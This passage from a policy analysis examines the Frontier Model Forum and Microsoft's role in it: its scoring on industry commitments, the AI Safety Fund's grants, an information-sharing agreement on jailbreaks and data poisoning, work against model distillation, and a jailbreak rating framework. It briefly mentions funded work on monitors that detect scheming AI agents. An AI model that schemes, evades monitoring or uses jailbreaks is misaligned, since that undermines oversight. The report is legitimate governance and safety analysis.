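The researchers turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders red-team its models, or probe them for dangerous abilities and weaknesses. They used only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed 75.6% of the time, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

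The average score was 53.3%. Microsoft scored 73.3% (22 of 30 points), fourth behind OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It earned two of the three points for protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), a commitment on which 11 companies scored zero. The points it missed included those for sharing non-public information with the government and for red-teaming for every category of risk in the commitments. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned either of these.

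The Forum's six members took the top six places, averaging 74.4% compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. This isn't good evidence that the Forum improves its members, although it looks like the opposite of Responsible Care, where members did worse. Amazon and Meta had belonged for only seven months when the scoring period ended, and most members are large companies with the staff to publish a lot about their work. Membership also helped earn a point for sharing information about risks, but one point out of 30 explains little of the gap.

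A more basic problem is that Wang and colleagues measured what companies disclosed, so a company could lose a point for something it did but didn't make public, or gain one for a policy it didn't follow well. King and Lenox could check chemical companies against their reported emissions, but AI companies have no comparable public record of harm. King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries.

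### Where the two sides disagree

The dispute comes down to four questions, and people can agree on the facts about the Forum and still answer them differently.

- Does the body add to law or replace it? Smith wanted both an industry body and a regulator. Some supporters of self-regulation are less attached to the regulator: Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed the latest White House pledges as a largely positive step towards a self-regulatory standard. Wheeler, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, argues that the public interest needs more than that. If binding law was never likely, even a weak body may be better than nothing. If it was likely, a weak body could do harm by making law seem less urgent.

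- Can research be independent if the companies pay for it? Chowdhury's answer would depend on who controls the money, which is why she liked Meta's trust. A defender of the Forum could instead ask whether researchers with its funding publish findings that embarrass its members.

- Can anyone hold the members to anything? Defenders rely on reputation and pressure from peers. The studies of Responsible Care suggest that these are weak without outside checks. Critics want penalties, or at least an auditor who can see what the public can't.

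- Does sharing information serve the public or the members? Meserole says the Forum should get information out to the public and policymakers, but it also runs a private channel. Secrecy alone doesn't prove the critics right, since INPO keeps its inspection reports confidential too. It matters more whether a warning leads companies to fix a danger to other people, or mainly helps them protect their own products.

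## What the Forum has done with its money and its members' information

The AI Safety Fund is the founders' main attempt to pay for independent scrutiny of their own models, something the Forum's critics doubted companies could do.

### The AI Safety Fund

The four founding companies announced the fund on 25 October 2023, along with the appointment of Meserole, who had directed the AI and emerging technology initiative at Brookings, as executive director. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, the companies and four philanthropic donors committed over $10 million. The donors were two American foundations, Packard and McGovern, and two individuals, Jaan Tallinn and Eric Schmidt. Both men had ties to the founding companies. Schmidt used to run Google, and Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was an early investor in Anthropic.

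The copy of the announcement in OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023) adds that the Packard Foundation had not yet formally committed its money and that the companies expected other partners to contribute. Two years later, the Forum still put the total at "over $10 million" and listed the same donors, with Schmidt Sciences in place of Schmidt personally. Any later contributions were therefore probably small.

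The money was mainly for new ways to evaluate models and for red teaming, especially for dangerous capabilities. It would go to independent researchers at universities, research institutions and start-ups. The companies called the fund an important part of keeping their White House pledge to help outsiders find and report weaknesses in their systems. Grants can do only part of that, because a researcher also needs access to the model, legal protection while probing it, and someone at the company who will act on the report.

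The fund began its first round of grants in April 2024, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. The companies had promised a call for proposals within a few months, but the fund instead invited the first grantees, who were to develop evaluations, benchmarks and red-teaming methods. The Forum didn't announce names or amounts, though it promised the names for July. The fund would pay only for research on models that companies had already deployed, so grantees couldn't use the money to test a model before release, when a warning would be most useful.

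The AI Safety Fund launched an open competition for biosecurity research in November 2024. Its request for proposals, *RFP* (2024), offered grants of $350,000 to $600,000 for projects of up to a year. The fund sought, for example, tests of whether a model could help someone hide the making of a biological weapon from the outside laboratories they used, and ways to remove dangerous knowledge from a model so that later training could not bring it back.

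On 11 December 2025 the Forum named 11 grantees, who had received more than $5 million in total. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports more than 100 proposals. The average grant was therefore about $455,000 or slightly more, and fewer than 11% of proposals succeeded.

Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, received a grant to build monitors that detect scheming by AI agents without access to the agents' inner workings. SecureBio is evaluating whether agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm. Morgan State University is comparing how well people do cybersecurity work with and without AI tools. Other grants went to the California Institute of Technology for detecting biological threats and to the University of Toronto for studying how groups of AI agents punish one another. The calls for proposals also covered synthetic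 content, such as AI-generated images, but no project's title mentions it.

Several of these projects could embarrass a Forum member. For instance, if SecureBio finds that an agent can complete a dangerous task, a member may well have built the agent's underlying model. The announcement gives only the projects' titles, so it doesn't show whether any has produced such a result.

The roughly $5 million not used for the second round covers the first round, the fund's running costs and any money not yet spent. The Forum hasn't announced the split.

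### How much Microsoft paid

The Forum does not appear to have published how much Microsoft or any other donor gave to the fund. Its announcements give only the combined total, without separating the companies' contributions from the philanthropists'. If the companies had paid for everything in equal parts, Microsoft would have given about $2.5 million. The philanthropists' contributions would lower that figure, and the companies may not have paid equal amounts.

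The copy of the Forum's tax return on Siviq shows no contributions received and no grants paid in the year to June 2024, although the first grant round began that April. The donors' money probably went to the fund's outside administrator without passing through the Forum's accounts.

Even paying for the whole fund would have cost Microsoft little compared with what it was spending on AI. In January 2023 Microsoft had announced a new multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI. Press reports put it at $10 billion, about a thousand times what all eight donors committed to the fund. The comparison is a little unfair, since Microsoft hoped to make money on its investment.

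Microsoft has since joined the backers of a larger fund, the Alignment Project, which supports research on making AI systems do what people intend. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) announced £27 million for the fund and 60 grants, selected from more than 800 applications. It also published the amount OpenAI contributed, £5.6 million, which shows that a fund of this kind can disclose what a company gave.

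### Who controls the fund

The fund's first administrator was the Meridian Institute, a non-profit consultancy that began in Colorado in 1997, working on conflicts over land, air and water. *About Meridian* lists its later subjects as climate, food, health, oceans and technology. The institute had no obvious stake in whether GPT-4 did badly on a test.

Meridian had help from an advisory committee of independent experts, experts from AI companies and people with grantmaking experience. The companies did not say how many seats each group would have or whether the committee could block a grant. Company experts are useful because they know which tests developers already run and which would produce no new information, but they could also steer money away from research that would cause trouble for their employers.

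The fund had some protection against this. It had a conflict-of-interest policy, and the November 2024 call described it as "independent of its funders" and promised that critical views of them would not rule out a proposal.

Meridian Institute (2025) announced on 12 May that it would wind down, citing a decline in upcoming work and poor funding conditions for American non-profits. The Forum dates the announcement to June. Meridian closed in July, and the Forum took control of the fund.

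In its notice of the move, the AI Safety Fund argued that the Forum's "close connection to leading frontier AI developers" and its ability to match research to new safety priorities would be valuable. This is a fair point, because a new test is more useful if the engineers who train models hear about it, and the Forum can reach them more easily than Meridian, a consultancy whose work ranged from climate to health. Applicants had also been waiting since January for a decision, and Meridian was laying off most of its staff, so someone had to take over quickly.

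But the same connection is also a problem, because each of the Forum's directors represents a company whose models the grantees may test. The Forum controls the money, and Amazon and Meta, which it doesn't list as donors, now appoint two of its six directors. The philanthropic donors have no seats on the board. A researcher who hopes for another grant has a reason to soften criticism of the members, even if nobody at the Forum asks for it.

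The Forum also has more discretion over the money that is left. An older version of the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page invited researchers to register their interest in future rounds. The current version instead reserves the remaining money for "narrowly-scoped research projects" on urgent bottlenecks. Neither the current page nor the December 2025 announcement mentions the advisory committee or repeats the promise about critical views.

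It is unclear who chose the 11 grantees. Applications on biosecurity closed in January 2025, four months before Meridian announced its closure, and the Forum published an article about grants on biological risks that June. Meridian may therefore have made some of the decisions.

Meridian's collapse is enough to explain the transfer, and nothing suggests that the companies planned it. Even so, the fund is less independent than the one they announced in 2023. The Forum could restore much of that independence by letting an outside panel choose the grantees and naming the panel's members. Another independent administrator might have been better still, though it could also fail, as Meridian did.

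### The information-sharing agreement

Microsoft and the other five members have also signed an agreement to warn each other about problems with frontier AI. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page dates the agreement to March 2025, twenty months after the founders promised to set up secure channels. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes about a year of work with the members' experts and lawyers on what the companies could share and what legal protection they needed.

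The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that let someone get around a model's safeguards or make it malfunction. They include jailbreaks and data poisoning, which means planting harmful material in a model's training data.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it. A company might share who is behind an attack, how it works or the technical traces it leaves.
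- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

Sharing information about jailbreaks could help because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on another's, sometimes with small changes. If Google finds one and tells Microsoft, Microsoft can protect its own products before criminals try it on them. Without a way to share these findings, each company has to discover the problem for itself, possibly after an attack.

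Information about capabilities of concern is probably the hardest to share. If a company found that its unreleased model could plan a cyberattack, warning the others to test for this would help everyone, but it would also reveal to competitors how good the model is. Because the agreement is voluntary, a company can withhold such information even when its commercial reasons for doing so are strongest.

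Only members take part in the agreement. The founders had promised channels between companies and governments, so it delivers only part of what they set out to do. Keeping the group small makes some sense at the start, because companies are more willing to reveal a weakness to five others than to fifty, and a leaked jailbreak can do real damage.

On 16 February 2026, nearly a year after the agreement, the Forum reported that members had "successfully shared" the information it covers. Its *Progress Update* mentions security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the exchange to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which could have either a harmless or a harmful purpose. For example, a security analyst or a criminal might ask how a computer virus spreads.

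The report gives no figures or specific examples. It doesn't list the companies that shared information, so Microsoft could have been the most active participant or contributed nothing. It also doesn't identify any weakness that a member fixed because of a warning.

The need for secrecy justifies withholding only some of this information. Publishing a working jailbreak would be reckless, but the Forum could report how many jailbreaks members shared in a year, how many members contributed, and how long they usually took to fix a problem. Those figures would let outsiders judge whether the exchange is busy or hardly used.

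The Forum planned to test sharing information with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers, and to build more channels with governments where needed. It published an issue brief on information sharing and incident reporting that May. Three of the Forum's founders, apparently not including Microsoft, are planning a standards body that, according to Stan, would set standards for reporting safety incidents.

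### Distillation

The most detailed public account of companies exchanging information through the Forum is Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). It reported on 6 April, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were sharing information to detect adversarial distillation, a way of copying their models.

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong "teacher" model and trains a weaker "student" model on the answers. The student picks up some of the teacher's abilities at a fraction of the cost. Companies often legitimately distil their own models. An outsider who wants to avoid detection can spread the questions over many accounts and several companies' models, so companies that share information may spot a pattern that none of them would see alone.

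Bloomberg mentioned Microsoft only as a founder of the Forum. Microsoft may have taken part, but there is no evidence that it did. It stood to benefit either way because it owns a large stake in OpenAI and sells access to OpenAI's models.

The companies' safety argument is that a student model can learn its teacher's skill at writing malicious code without learning to refuse such requests. The companies also worry that Chinese imitations could threaten national security, according to Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026). Chinese state media called the report evidence of American "anxiety" about China's rapid progress.

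The commercial motive is at least as strong. A company that spends billions on a model loses money if a competitor can copy much of it and sell the result cheaply, so it would want to stop the copying even if the copy had perfect safeguards. By contrast, when a company warns others about a jailbreak that helps with bioweapons, the public benefits directly and the company may gain nothing.

The exchange probably serves both purposes, to degrees that depend on how the companies use the information. The safety case is strongest if they concentrate on people trying to extract dangerous abilities, in cyberattacks or biology for example, and much weaker if they go after anyone who copies a model's ability to write marketing emails. It isn't clear from Bloomberg's report which they are doing. The Forum described its March 2025 agreement as narrowly scoped to risks to national security and public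 safety, but some distillation falls outside that scope.

Cooperation against cheaper rivals also raises the antitrust questions that apply to any agreement among competitors. Sharing evidence that someone broke the rules is different from agreeing on prices, but customers could still end up with fewer cheap alternatives, and they have no way to check how far the cooperation goes.

### The jailbreak rating framework

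*New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported on 10 November that the Forum had proposed a rating system for jailbreaks, similar to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) that security teams use to rank software flaws. The Forum has published the proposal, so outsiders can examine it.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* explains why companies might need a common way to rate jailbreaks. Some jailbreaks produce answers of little practical use, while others could give an attacker dangerous abilities. Without a common method, two companies may rate the same jailbreak differently, or a company may fix a minor problem before a serious one.

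The framework combines scores in four categories: capability gain (roughly, how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do), capability scope (how wide a range of abilities it unlocks), ease of deployment (how easy it is to use) and ease of discovery (how easily someone else could find it). A jailbreak that gets a model to explain a well-known attack would presumably rate low, even if anyone could use it. One that reliably produces working attacks on new targets would rate much higher, especially if an amateur could copy and paste it.

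Version 1.0 covers only jailbreaks for cyberattacks, and the Forum calls it preliminary. The Forum still has to test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings, and whether higher ratings correspond to greater risk. These gaps are serious because the framework is meant to make ratings consistent. The Forum is accepting public comments until 21 December 2026 and will consider them with its members.

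Natasha Crampton endorsed the framework for Microsoft, saying that it "lays important groundwork" for identifying the most consequential threats and strengthening safeguards. This is one of the few recent statements about the Forum's work that clearly come from Microsoft, and it is fairly cautious. Amazon's and Google DeepMind's representatives said that their companies had contributed to the framework, but in her statement Crampton did not mention any contribution by Microsoft or commit it to using the ratings. Anthropic and OpenAI also supplied statements, but Meta did not.

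Independent researchers could also use the framework to show that a jailbreak deserves urgent attention. But the announcement doesn't commit any member to publishing its ratings or to meeting a deadline for fixing severe jailbreaks, so a company could leave one unfixed and the public might never find out.

### The advisory board

The founders promised in July 2023 that the Forum would set up an advisory board "over the coming months". According to the Frontier Model Forum's website, the board would help guide strategy and priorities. The four companies repeated the promise in October, when they announced the AI Safety Fund.

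There is no public sign that this board exists. The Forum's return for its first year describes work on governing documents, policies and hiring but doesn't mention it, and neither does the Forum's current account of its governance. The fund's advisory committee was a separate body that helped Meridian with grants and had no role in guiding the Forum.

The Forum may have appointed advisers without announcing it, but a secret board would do little to reassure critics who wanted outsiders involved. It hasn't publicly explained what happened to the plan for an advisory board. Microsoft signed both announcements and has always had a seat on the operating board, so it shares responsibility for the broken promise with the other three founders.
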